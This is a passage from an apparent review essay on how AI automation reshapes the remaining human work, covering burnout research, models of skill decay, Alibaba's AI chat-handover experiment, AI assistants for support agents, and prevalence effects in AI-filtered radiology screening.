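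Wu (2023) pooled 80 samples in *Customer Mistreatment and its Effect on Service Employees’ Well-being* and describes the effects as ranging from "moderately small to moderately large". In two single studies, the correlation between mistreatment and exhaustion was 0.36 among 1,627 Chinese nurses (*Patient mistreatment, social sharing of negative events and emotional exhaustion*) and 0.43 among 217 sharing-economy workers (*Managing the value Co-creation of peer service providers in the sharing economy*). A correlation of 0.4 means that differences in mistreatment account for about 16 percent of the differences in exhaustion between people.

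Emotional labour in general has a weaker link to burnout. *Relationships between emotional labor, job burnout, and emotional intelligence*, a meta-analysis, puts the correlation at 0.25, averaged over 13 samples whose results varied widely. The link between workload and burnout looks much stronger. *Work Demands, Burnout, and Withdrawal Behaviors Among Healthcare Workers* reports a correlation of 0.58 between work overload and burnout or exhaustion, though from only six studies.

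Taken at face value, these figures suggest that cutting staff would harm the remaining workers more than leaving them with ruder callers, but the comparison is rough because the studies cover different occupations and use different questionnaires. The figure for overload may also be too high, since an exhausted person is more likely to call the same workload excessive. It also conflicts with the weak links between job stressors and burnout that Bianchi, Swingler and Schonfeld report.

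Cause and effect are uncertain for mistreatment too. Arvan and colleagues discuss newer research on whether mistreatment leads employees to behave badly towards customers and employers, or whether the bad behaviour leads to the mistreatment. An agent who is already worn out may be curt with callers, who then get angry. But some evidence covers more than employees' reported feelings. *Interaction-related stressors and resources*, a German review, describes a survey of bank employees in which dealing with rude customers was associated with lower sales and more days of absence.

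Studies that ask employees how often customers abuse them come closer to measuring abuse per day than abuse per call. In the invented call centre, abuse rose much less per hour than per call, and the hourly figure is probably the better guide to how much more exhausted the agents would be.

### Whether easy cases give recovery

If contact with ordinary customers doesn't increase burnout, easy calls probably do agents little harm. But they may not help agents recover from hard calls as much as call-centre managers often suggest, because agents still have to listen, type and stay polite.

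Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of agents the same hard calls over the same hours, with easy calls in between for one group and idle minutes for the other. A third group would take its hard calls back to back and finish early. The researchers would measure fatigue during the shift and at the end. If the idle minutes worked as well as the easy calls, the manager could leave the password calls to the chatbot and pay agents for pauses between hard calls.

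Other kinds of study provide less direct evidence. Research on micro-breaks, pauses of a few minutes, compares working with stopping, so even a clear benefit would be little evidence that easy calls help workers recover. Studies of task order are more relevant if people do the same cases in a different sequence, but many outcomes an employer might record, such as speed, don't measure recovery. Finishing an easy task may also give people a sense of progress, which could improve their mood without making them less tired.

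The claim that easy calls help workers recover is plausible, but Wu's thesis offers thin support for it. Employees whom customers had mistreated were more exhausted in the evening, felt worse the next morning and were more exhausted again the next evening. If a night at home doesn't fully restore them, a four-minute password call seems unlikely to. Still, a break might stop strain from building up even if it can't undo it afterwards, and measurements a day apart can't detect changes from one call to the next.

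### Why harder work could be better work

Taking away routine work could also improve a job. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham argued that people find work more meaningful when it uses a variety of skills, and feel more responsible for it when they have autonomy. A support agent who used to spend all morning resetting passwords might find it more meaningful to sort out the accounts of customers who have died. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites surveys in which learning and career prospects were central to whether people take, keep or leave a job.

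Bainbridge also reports some support for this view from a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues of people who worked with control systems. Operators of more complex processes tended to have less stress and better health, as did operators of processes that were easier to control. Operators with a richer pattern of activities felt they achieved more. These are correlations, and managers may well give the most complex processes to their most capable operators. But the findings count against the assumption that complex work is stressful in itself.

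Whether the remaining work is good or bad may depend on how much control workers have over it. Stress researchers distinguish challenges, which are demanding but offer a chance to learn or achieve something, from hindrances, which only get in the way. A disputed payment is a challenge if a customer service agent can investigate it and decide the outcome, but if she can only read out a policy she can't change, it's a hindrance, and her skill can do little to improve the call.

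It is uncertain whether the work becomes more varied. Exceptions differ from each other more than password resets do, but the agent no longer alternates between easy and hard cases. Both predictions can also be right about the same person, because exhaustion and satisfaction depend partly on different features of a job. She may find the work more meaningful and go home more tired, so a survey that measures only one of these would miss the other.

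### How much practice keeps a skill

Singh and colleagues built a model of how a worker's skill changes when an AI shares the work. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applied it to five occupations. The change in skill from one period to the next is:

*(α − s) × (1 − π) × [φπh − γ(1 − h)]*

Here *s* is the worker's skill without AI and *α* is the AI's capability on the same scale. The AI fails on a case with probability *π*. The worker works through a share *h* of cases instead of approving the AI's answer. Workers learn at rate *φ* and lose skill at rate *γ*. The equation covers workers less capable than the AI.

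Inside the square brackets, the first term is learning and the second is erosion. Skill holds steady when they are equal, so that *φπh = γ(1 − h)*. Solving for *h* gives the smallest share of cases that people must work through to keep their skill:

*h = γ / (γ + φπ)*

For radiology, Bauer sets *γ* at 0.45, *φ* at 0.40 and *π* at 0.10. The share is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.04), or about 92 percent. If the AI fails on only 5 percent of scans, the share rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.02), or about 96 percent.

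A more reliable AI raises the required share because, in this model, people learn from the AI's failures. Halving the failure rate halves what a radiologist learns from a given number of scans, but she still loses skill at the same rate on the scans she leaves to the AI, so she has to work through more scans to compensate. Under this model, the radiologists in the Córdoba trial, whose workload fell by 63.6 percent, would eventually lose skill.

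Bauer chose plausible orders of magnitude for these inputs, based partly on a contested study of skill loss in colonoscopy, rather than estimating them from data on individual radiologists. Raising or lowering the erosion rate by half still gives a required share of 85 to 94 percent. The result is much more sensitive to assumptions about learning.

Employers may also have the least reason to pay for practice when people need it most. In Singh and colleagues' model, human backup is worth less to a firm as the AI becomes more reliable, so a firm whose workers can't leave cuts back on practice. If workers can move, they prefer employers who build their skills, and competition for them can push firms to provide more practice. This pressure is strongest for workers whose skill is already close to the AI's level.

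### Which cases teach

People probably learn from more than the AI's failures. Bainbridge argues that knowledge develops through use and feedback, neither of which requires a machine to go wrong. A radiologist who reads a normal scan without help and later finds out she was right has practised recognising normal scans.

Suppose instead that every case a person works through teaches as much as a failure does. The required share is then *γ / (γ + φ)*, or 53 percent with Bauer's radiology figures, and no longer depends on the AI's reliability. Bauer considers a case in between, where checking a correct answer teaches half as much as dealing with a failure. The share is then 67 percent. A more reliable AI still raises the requirement, but a hospital could automate a third of its scans rather than a twelfth.

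Bauer thinks people learn little from checking correct answers. He cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers judged mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That is evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't measure how much people learn from cases where the AI is right, which Bauer calls the most valuable quantity in the model to measure directly. A department could have radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's.

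A second difficulty is that the model assumes failures happen at random, whereas many employers try to send people the cases that AI can't handle. A person given a random tenth of the cases would see about a tenth of the failures, but if routing worked perfectly, she could see every failure in the same number of cases. She would get far more of the practice that she needs according to the model, though she would still lose whatever she had learned from the ordinary cases.

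The model represents skill with a single number, so it can't separate these effects. It also assumes that people who are better than the AI keep their skill unchanged, and an agent who handles only what the chatbot can't may be one of those people. The formula is therefore more useful for radiologists who approve AI readings than for agents who handle exceptions. Even for radiologists, 92 percent is an illustration rather than a target.

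### Better checking, weaker reserves

In Singh and colleagues' model, a worker who is less capable than the AI improves output only when the AI fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, instead model people who look for errors with the help of an automated checker, so their skill is useful even while the checker works. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled people to find, so an organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the cost of errors pays for less practice. Gan and Gan's simulation compares three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checkers.

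| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, people get no routine practice and miss nearly four in five errors when it first fails. Retraining starts at once and closes most of the gap within ten periods. Over a long run of working periods and failures, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors on average, 8.8 percent against 15.0 percent with the worst. Its managers have accepted worse performance in a rare failure in exchange for better performance the rest of the time, which isn't careless. The percentages come from invented inputs, but they show why good results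 with the AI running are poor evidence that people could manage without it.

A plan to retrain staff after a failure doesn't protect the work they check in the meantime. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses a tenth of its skill each period and gets nothing from new training until the fourth period after the failure. To avoid falling below 1 before then, its skill level must start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37. This calculation assumes somebody notices the failure. If an AI wrongly closes cases without any sign of trouble, nobody has a reason to start retraining, so Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing the checker on new cases as well as testing the people.

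To test staff, an organisation can plant known errors among correct cases and have them look for the errors without the AI. It should also count false alarms, because someone who rejects every case will catch every error. Accepting more false alarms can also be a stopgap. In the simulation, when the checker first fails at the organisation with the best checker, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent raises detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

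Some industries already require practice. Licensed operators of US nuclear reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check automated work, with periodic tests and a minimum amount of unaided checking. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than on hours worked.

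## Field experiments in customer service

Practice maintains workers' skills, but workers also have to use those skills when they receive a case the AI is failing to handle. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Alibaba's randomised experiment of August 2024, in which workers took over chats that an AI had started. Most other field experiments in customer service have instead tested AI that assists workers.

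### How Alibaba ran the experiment

Taobao's support workers were remote gig workers who answered about three customers at a time by text. Alibaba paid them per chat, at a rate that depended on the quality of their service. Before the experiment, a simpler chatbot already dealt with customers first, so both groups of workers were used to handling the problems it couldn't solve. Many of their customers were unhappy. The average rating was 3.57 out of 5, and 43 percent of chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week.

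The new AI used a large language model to identify the customer's problem, ask questions and apply a standard solution. Each chat eligible for the AI was still assigned to one worker, who finished it herself if she stepped in or if the monitoring software transferred it to her. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a customer who paid 653 asks why the refund was only 598. The AI replies that the refund has gone through and there is no issue. The worker who takes over finds that the refund left out a service fee and returns the rest.

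From 15 August, 302 workers had the AI and 345 did not. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the first and second halves of the month. With the AI, eligible chats became about 15 percent shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on the five-point scale. Repeat contacts did not clearly change in the main analysis, which used daily averages, but rose by 2.5 percentage points in a check using hourly averages. Across all chats, the great majority of which did not involve the AI, service became about 3 percent faster, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

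### The chats people kept

Service improved slightly in the chats that workers still handled from start to finish. These chats became 1.8 percent shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Wang and colleagues think that workers with the AI had more attention to spare. Activity logs support this, because these workers switched away from a chat less often and spent six seconds less on other things while it was open.

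Six seconds is small compared with the 213 seconds that workers spent away from each chat on average. Each treated worker supervised an average of fewer than 40 AI chats in 17 days, and the AI finished only about 13 of those alone. The AI therefore took less than one chat a day off each worker, which seems unlikely to noticeably improve all the others.

Pay could be part of the explanation. For the chats that people kept, Alibaba still based pay on both number and quality, but Wang and colleagues mention only number when they describe pay for AI-eligible chats. If ratings on AI-eligible chats no longer affected pay, workers had a reason to give more attention to the chats whose ratings still did. Wang and colleagues don't test this.

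The improvement is also weak evidence about what happens when workers are left with mostly hard chats, because so few chats were AI-eligible that the rest were barely harder on average than the full set. Alibaba also didn't change its routing. Workers with the AI were responsible for as many chats at once as before, and the mix of issues stayed about the same. After-sales problems, for example, made up 47 percent of chats both before and during the trial. Workers might react quite differently if they lost 60 percent of their chats, all of them easy.

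### What happened after each kind of takeover

To see when human help worked, Wang and colleagues grouped the 11,069 chats that the AI started according to how they went. They paired each one with a chat handled by a worker without the AI, matching on twelve characteristics, including the type of issue, the worker's past ratings and how upset the customer sounded in the first message.

| How the AI's chat went | Chats | Duration, compared with a person alone | Repeat contacts within a week | Customer rating |
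|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |
| Technical escalation: the problem was beyond the AI | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: software detected frustration or doubt | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |

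The paper reports changes in duration in log points, which are close to percentages only when they are small. The figure for emotional escalations is 0.408, so those chats lasted *e*^0.408, or about 1.5, times as long. Because duration runs from the customer's first contact to the end of the chat, a longer chat doesn't necessarily mean more work for the person who took over. She may have been serving other customers while the AI was talking.

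Workers dealt well with technical escalations. Customers waited longer, but they were as satisfied as if a person had answered from the start and no more likely to contact support again. Emotional escalations went much worse on every measure.

Emotional escalations were rare, however, so they explain only a small part of the overall fall in ratings. When each type is weighted by its number of chats, about two-thirds of the fall comes from chats the AI finished alone and less than a fifth from emotional escalations. Nearly three-quarters of the chats the AI finished alone were about payments, and those customers were no more likely than others to come back. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the way the AI communicated. It can apparently solve a customer's problem and still leave her less satisfied than a person would.

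The comparison between types of escalation is weaker evidence than the overall results, because Alibaba randomised workers, not escalations. Matching makes the chats alike at the start, but the software labelled a chat emotional because of what happened later. Suppose one customer in ten will lose her temper over a refused refund, whoever answers her. The software puts these customers in a separate group among the AI's chats, but they are mixed in with calm customers among the chats that people handled alone. The emotional group would then have lower ratings even if the AI had provoked nobody.

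The drop of 0.928 points therefore combines added frustration with anger that would have occurred anyway, and the paper's data can't show how much each contributed. Running the same monitoring software on the chats that people handled alone would help, because researchers could then compare angry customers in both groups. The estimate also rests on only 446 ratings from the 1,908 chats in this comparison.

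The bias probably goes the other way for chats that the AI finished alone. Neither the software nor the worker detected a problem in these chats, so they should compare well with ordinary ones. Customers still rated them far lower, which makes the finding more convincing.

### Less effort for angry customers

Workers did less for customers in emotional escalations. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in the other two kinds of takeover. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to rate what the workers wrote, and its ratings matched those of human raters in at least 92 percent of cases. It rated workers as proactive in 44 percent of emotional escalations and 57 or 58 percent of the other takeovers. Workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions in emotional escalations.

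Workers showed about the same empathy in all three kinds of takeover. The average score was 1.7 on a scale where 1 means a mechanical reply and 2 means general or templated sympathy. Angry customers got about as much sympathy as other customers but less help with their problem.

The gaps are modest and are simple averages, not adjusted for differences between the chats. Workers also replied about a second more slowly in emotional escalations than in technical ones, but that difference is within the margin of error. The gaps may partly reflect the type of problem, since 58 percent of emotional escalations were about payments, compared with 41 percent of technical ones. But 54 percent of the chats in which workers stepped in unprompted were also about payments, and workers put as much effort into those chats as into technical escalations, so the type of problem is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

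Wang and colleagues interpret the lower effort as learned helplessness, a theory that the psychologists Steven Maier and Martin Seligman set out in 1976. People who find that their actions don't affect an outcome may stop trying, even when they could succeed. A worker who takes over a chat with a furious customer may decide that nothing she does will help, make little effort, and get the poor rating she expected.

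This is plausible, but nobody asked the workers what they thought. They also had few chances to learn helplessness from the AI's failures, since each treated worker took over only about three emotional escalations during the trial. Any helplessness they had learned probably came from months or years of dealing with other angry customers.

There are simpler explanations. A customer who has given up may write less, leaving the agent less to answer. Taobao's standard procedures may not allow the remedy the customer wants. Agents paid per chat also lose money by spending another ten minutes on a customer who will probably leave one star anyway, so salaried agents might try harder.

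The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If pay is the problem, the company could pay more for difficult takeovers. If the workers are right that they can't help, they need more authority, such as permission to offer a refund. Training them to be more persistent would help only if they are giving up on customers they could still win back.

### When people take over

Timing may matter as much as the cause of the failure. The paper's averages imply that customers had about seven exchanges with the AI before an emotional escalation, compared with about three before a technical one and between three and four before a worker stepped in unprompted. This helps explain why emotional escalations lasted so long, since much of the extra time came before the worker arrived.

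Wang and colleagues argue that early takeovers work better because the customer is not yet very angry and the worker still thinks it's worth trying. Ratings fell much less when workers stepped in on their own judgement than in emotional escalations, and repeat contacts may even have fallen. But Alibaba didn't record whether these workers had noticed a technical problem or an emotional one, so some of the customers may never have been close to anger.

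In emotional escalations, late handovers and customer anger also occur together by design, because the software calls in a worker only after it detects signs of frustration. Alibaba could separate the two by randomly varying the software's sensitivity. Calling in workers at the first hint of irritation would save some chats, but workers would also have to take over many that the AI could have finished, and they already took over 65 percent.

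Having a human take over earlier doesn't help if the customer is already fed up with machines. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard studied such customers at an American meal-delivery company, where AI suggested replies to human agents during 2021. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, when a chatbot had failed and the agent then answered very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies helped rebuild trust in these chats.

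Added frustration can therefore show up as suspicion as well as anger, and an agent may have to convince the customer that she is a person before she can help. The finding also complicates Wang and colleagues' interpretation of slower replies at Alibaba as a sign that workers had lost interest, because a pause may help after a bot has failed.

The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* report that agents at the meal-delivery company also copied fewer of the AI's suggestions when a chatbot had just failed to understand the customer. The drop was under two percentage points. The agents may have trusted the AI less after seeing a bot fail, or guessed that the customer was tired of automated replies, but Zhang and Narayandas couldn't tell which.

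Failed automation can also send more people to the queue for human agents. Wang and colleagues cite another team's 2023 field experiment, *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, in which a voice system reduced complaints in some cases. But when the system misrecognised speech, customers asked for human service more often and had worse experiences. A call centre that counts only the calls its voice system settles would miss this extra work. Such failures could also help explain why some agents report angrier customers, although the experiment studied customers' behaviour, not agents' wellbeing.

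### Specialised or mixed roles

Every Alibaba worker who supervised the AI also handled ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues consider an alternative in which some workers only supervise and others only handle chats that the AI can't take. A worker who only supervised could notice trouble sooner and step in before the customer lost patience. But she might gradually forget how to do the ordinary work, and most of the customers she dealt with would be people the AI had just failed to help.

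About 13 percent of takeovers in the trial were emotional escalations. At that rate, a specialist who handled 50 takeovers a day would get six or seven emotional escalations, twice as many as the average worker in the trial got in 17 days. If workers do give up on angry customers because they have learned from experience that effort is useless, a specialist would reach that conclusion much faster.

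In mixed roles, workers supervise the AI and also serve other customers themselves. This keeps their knowledge current and may explain the better ratings on the chats they kept. But a worker busy with two other customers may not notice that an AI chat is going wrong.

A company could also rotate people, with each worker supervising for an hour or two and then returning to ordinary chats, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Nobody has yet tested these options against each other. Using specialists makes sense if they would step in sooner, which is untested, but it also risks exhausting them, which the trial didn't measure. Alibaba gave the AI to all its workers the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group for studying burnout later.

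For now, mixed roles seem safer where AI takes few chats, because the angry customers it hands over are spread across many workers. As AI takes more chats, each worker will get more of these customers, and the advantage of mixed roles will shrink.

### When AI only assists

Several other experiments have tested AI that drafts replies for agents, and they offer some evidence on whether it could make the remaining cases easier.

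The best-known study is *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who examined 5,172 agents providing technical support for business software. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with the assistant. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

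Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. This suggests that the hostility agents face depends partly on how quickly and competently they answer, as well as on who calls.

The 2023 working paper also reported lower attrition, mainly among newer agents. This finding is less certain than the one on productivity. An agent leaves only once, so the researchers couldn't compare the same agent's attrition before and after she got the assistant. The company may also have given the assistant first to agents it expected to stay.

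Alibaba tested an AI assistant in early 2024, a few months before it let AI handle chats alone. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company randomly gave the assistant to about half of 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestion, and they used it in only about a fifth of chats.

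Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1 percent, or about six seconds, and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points. Customers were just as likely to come back about the same issue within three days, so there is no sign that the agents solved more of their problems.

The weakest agents gained most from the AI assistant, but the top fifth got lower ratings and more of their customers came back for more help. When these top agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that already worked. They doubt that the top agents relied on it too much, because those agents used it less than others did.

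In the later trial, where AI handled whole chats, workers switched away from their other chats less often. The AI assistant thus seems to have distracted Alibaba's best agents, while handing whole chats to AI let workers concentrate slightly more. The two trials used different systems and different workers, so the contrast is only suggestive. It is still relevant to a company that gives its best people both the hardest cases and an assistant. Alibaba's matching system also uses agents' past performance, so the top agents may have been getting different cases from everyone else.

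The meal-delivery experiment is more encouraging about difficult conversations. It covered 138 agents and over 250,000 chats, and the company randomly chose when each agent got the assistant. Agents replied 22 percent faster with it, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, and their messages became more empathetic and informative. The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* show that customers' moods improved most in chats that had started badly. The company didn't give easier chats to agents with AI, so a change in case mix is unlikely to explain this.

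Customers who came back with a repeated complaint benefited much less. In such chats, the AI gave agents more information but not better solutions. One customer kept receiving the wrong meals because the company had opened a new fulfilment centre. The AI could help the agent find the cause and offer a credit, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution".

Workers therefore need different help with difficult conversations than with problems that are hard to fix. Better wording may persuade a customer not to cancel her subscription, but it does little for one whose deliveries will go wrong again next week. If automation removes the simple requests and leaves workers with repeated complaints, an assistant will probably help less than these averages suggest.

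Agents also copied the AI's suggestions word for word slightly more often as the day went on, with an increase of nearly three percentage points after 50 chats. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that tired agents copied more to save effort. If so, agents may check suggestions least carefully at the end of a shift, when they have dealt with the greatest number of difficult customers.

### How agents felt

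Few of these experiments included agents' own reports of how they were doing. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas had agents at the meal-delivery company rate their mood at the end of every working day, on a seven-point scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy". The company used the AI assistant only in its chat service, and some agents also worked on the phone or by email.

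On average, agents' moods were worse with AI, but the effect depended on whether they worked only in chat. Chat-only agents felt better with the assistant, especially if they were new. The typical agent without it needed more than a year's experience to feel as good as a beginner who had it. Agents who also worked on the phone or by email felt worse after it arrived. On days when they worked in chat, their moods did not clearly differ from those of chat-only agents, so the drop seems to have come on the days without AI.

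Zhang and Narayandas think that once these agents had seen how easy a chat could be with the assistant, phone calls without it felt harder than before. The company said that each channel's share of inquiries stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the phone work had simply grown. But the company didn't randomly assign agents to channels, and those who worked in several may have differed from the others in ways that affected their mood.

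At Alibaba, customers gave higher ratings to the chats that workers handled without AI. At the meal-delivery company, agents were less happy when they worked without it. Both could happen in a workplace with mixed roles, where a manager who looked only at customer ratings would conclude that mixing the work had been good for agents too.

The assistant also made extreme moods less common. It roughly doubled the odds of an agent reporting a neutral or good day rather than a bad one. Among good days, it cut the odds of "very happy", rather than "happy" or "somewhat happy", by about three-fifths. In interviews, agents said they found solving a customer's problem rewarding. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that an agent who clicks on a suggested reply may not know whether she or the AI deserves the credit.

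An agent who handles only the cases that AI can't solve would have no such doubt and could be prouder of each success, but she might also succeed less often. An agent who resets 30 passwords gets thanked 30 times, while one who spends the day on disputed payments may have to tell several customers no.

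## Experiments on judging remaining cases and checking closed ones

Mistakes are easier to count in breast screening than in customer support. A biopsy or two years of follow-up usually shows whether a woman had cancer, but a low customer rating doesn't prove that a support agent made the wrong decision. Researchers can therefore test in breast screening whether people become more or less accurate when AI removes normal cases from their queue.

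### Rare cancers and common ones

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare and to raise more false alarms when it is common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for this effect among radiologists at a large academic hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. They spread these out so that only about 1 percent of all the scans the radiologists screened showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a test session of about three hours, where half the scans showed cancer.

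The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in ordinary work and 12 percent in the test. All six readers in the test found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed, so those seven were visible to someone who expected to find cancer. False alarms rose from 20 to 27 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms of 758 Swedish women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The hospital's records showed what radiologists had decided during ordinary screening. Three radiologists then read the same scans without being told how many showed cancer. At least six weeks later, they read them again with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and scored each one.

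| Reading conditions | Cancers missed | Healthy scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues: ordinary work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Evans and colleagues: test, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues: original screening | 39% | 2% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues: test, 50% cancers, no AI | 19% | 33% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues: test, 50% cancers, with AI | 25% | 14% |

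### The queue or the test

Both studies compare clinical work with a test, so some of the difference may come from the readers knowing that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should, if anything, try harder for real patients. That is a good reason to doubt that they were careless in the clinic. But readers can flag every doubtful scan in a test because a false alarm doesn't send anyone for a biopsy. They would then miss fewer cancers even if the mix of cases had stayed the same.

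There is some evidence that tests have this effect. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, a laboratory study, five experienced radiologists flagged between 18.5 and 34 percent of scans when they could flag as many as they liked. The usual rate for a first screening in Australia is 10 percent. The paper suggests that they may have flagged more because their decisions affected no patients, because they expected extra cancers in a test, or because they had no earlier images for comparison.

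Experiments that change only the mix avoid this problem. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which non-experts missed more targets when targets were rare. They also cite a laboratory study by David Gur's group in which changing the share of abnormal scans did not affect how well readers told them from normal ones, though a later analysis found that it shifted the readers' confidence. The mix therefore probably has an effect of its own, but the 18-point gap in misses that Evans and colleagues found reflects both the mix and the test.

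### The same ability with a different threshold

Signal detection theory explains how a radiologist's mistakes can change while her skill stays the same. Each scan gives her some level of suspicion, and she flags it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Suppose her suspicion averages 0 for healthy scans and 2 for cancers, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If she lowers her threshold, she catches more cancers but also flags more healthy scans, although she is no better at telling the two apart.

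The best threshold depends on how common cancer is. If healthy scans outnumber cancers by *N* to 1, and missing a cancer is *K* times as bad as a false alarm, it is:

*threshold = 1 + ½ ln(N / K)*

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. *N*, the number of healthy scans per cancer, is 99, so the best threshold is 1.80. At that threshold, the radiologist catches 58 percent of the cancers and flags 3.6 percent of the healthy scans. An AI then removes 80 percent of the healthy scans and, optimistically, none of the cancers. *N* falls to 19.8 and the best threshold to about 1. The radiologist now catches 84 percent of the cancers and flags 16 percent of the remaining healthy scans.

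She now catches a larger share of cancers (her sensitivity), but the share of healthy scans she correctly passes (her specificity) has fallen from 96 to 84 percent. She still flags fewer healthy women in total, 317 instead of 356, because far fewer of them are on her list. Specificity can therefore be lower in the remaining cases without causing more unnecessary follow-up, but only recall rates from live screening can show whether that happens.

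Neither reader study fits this model exactly. If the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had caught 88 percent of the cancers only by lowering their threshold, they should have flagged about 42 percent of the healthy scans, but they flagged 27 percent. They may also have searched more thoroughly, since people tend to give up sooner when targets are rare. With only 50 cancers and 50 healthy scans, the difference could also be due to chance.

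In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the mismatch goes the other way. By the same calculation, the original radiologists could have caught 81 percent of the cancers while flagging about 6 percent of the healthy scans, but the test readers flagged 33 percent. The test readers were different people and had no earlier images or biopsy history, so they were probably worse at telling cancers from healthy scans, and a lower threshold explains only part of the lost specificity.

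### Too many of the same kind

A lopsided queue can also cause the opposite mistake. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people judge whether galaxies were "smooth" or "non-smooth" in 150 pictures that an AI had passed on. People got 72 percent of the smooth galaxies right when half the pictures were smooth, 62 percent when nine in ten were, and 79 percent when one in ten was. They did worst on whichever kind was common, whereas the prevalence effect predicts that they would do worst on the rare kind.

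Pesenti and colleagues think people grew suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. Participants had seen six examples of each kind beforehand and never learned whether their answers were right, so it was natural to expect an even split. Radiologists know that cancer is rare, which may be why they make the other mistake.

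If expectations matter this much, an employer who changes the routing should tell workers what the new mix looks like. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest this, but they didn't test it. They did find that common routing rules skew the mix of cases sent to people. They tried three rules on chest X-rays, using an AI trained on images in which only about 3 percent showed a collapsed lung. When the rules sent people a tenth of the X-rays, that tenth included 38 to 48 percent of all the collapsed lungs.

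### Cases the AI declined

Developers often test such rules on old human decisions, assuming that people will judge a case the same way when they know an AI has declined it. Three experiments on this assumption had different results.

In the most encouraging experiment, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023, *Human-AI Collaboration*) asked 196 people to identify objects in 20 distorted photographs. People got 67.1 percent right when the photographs were selected at random. When an AI chose which ones to give them, they got 84.5 percent right if they were told about it and 83.7 percent if they weren't. People were also more satisfied with the task when the AI chose, apparently because they felt more capable.

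This AI had learned which photographs people find easy, and it gave them the ones where it expected them to do better than it would. It would have got only 60 percent of those right. So the remaining cases were easier for people than the full set, as can happen in Ide and Talamàs's model when people and machines find different things hard. The experiment shows that people don't always dislike being left with what the AI can't do, though a ten-minute task can't show whether the satisfaction would last.

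Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied an AI that sorted wildlife photographs by whether they contained an animal and left the ones it was unsure about to people. At the setting the researchers chose, people would have had to check about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000, but those were hard for people too. The 198 participants got 58.4 percent right when they were told nothing about the AI's part, little better than guessing. They got 61.9 percent right when a message told them that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they concentrated harder.

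Showing them the AI's guess made them less accurate. People and the AI tended to go wrong on the same photographs, so its wrong guesses came where people were least sure. When participants saw only the AI's guess and it was wrong, they got 41.9 percent right, below the 50 percent expected by chance. A company that escalates doubtful cases might therefore do better to tell workers that the AI was unsure but hide its guess, at least until they have formed their own opinion.

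In medicine, a message about deferral may be less helpful. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and the AI predicted each condition separately. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

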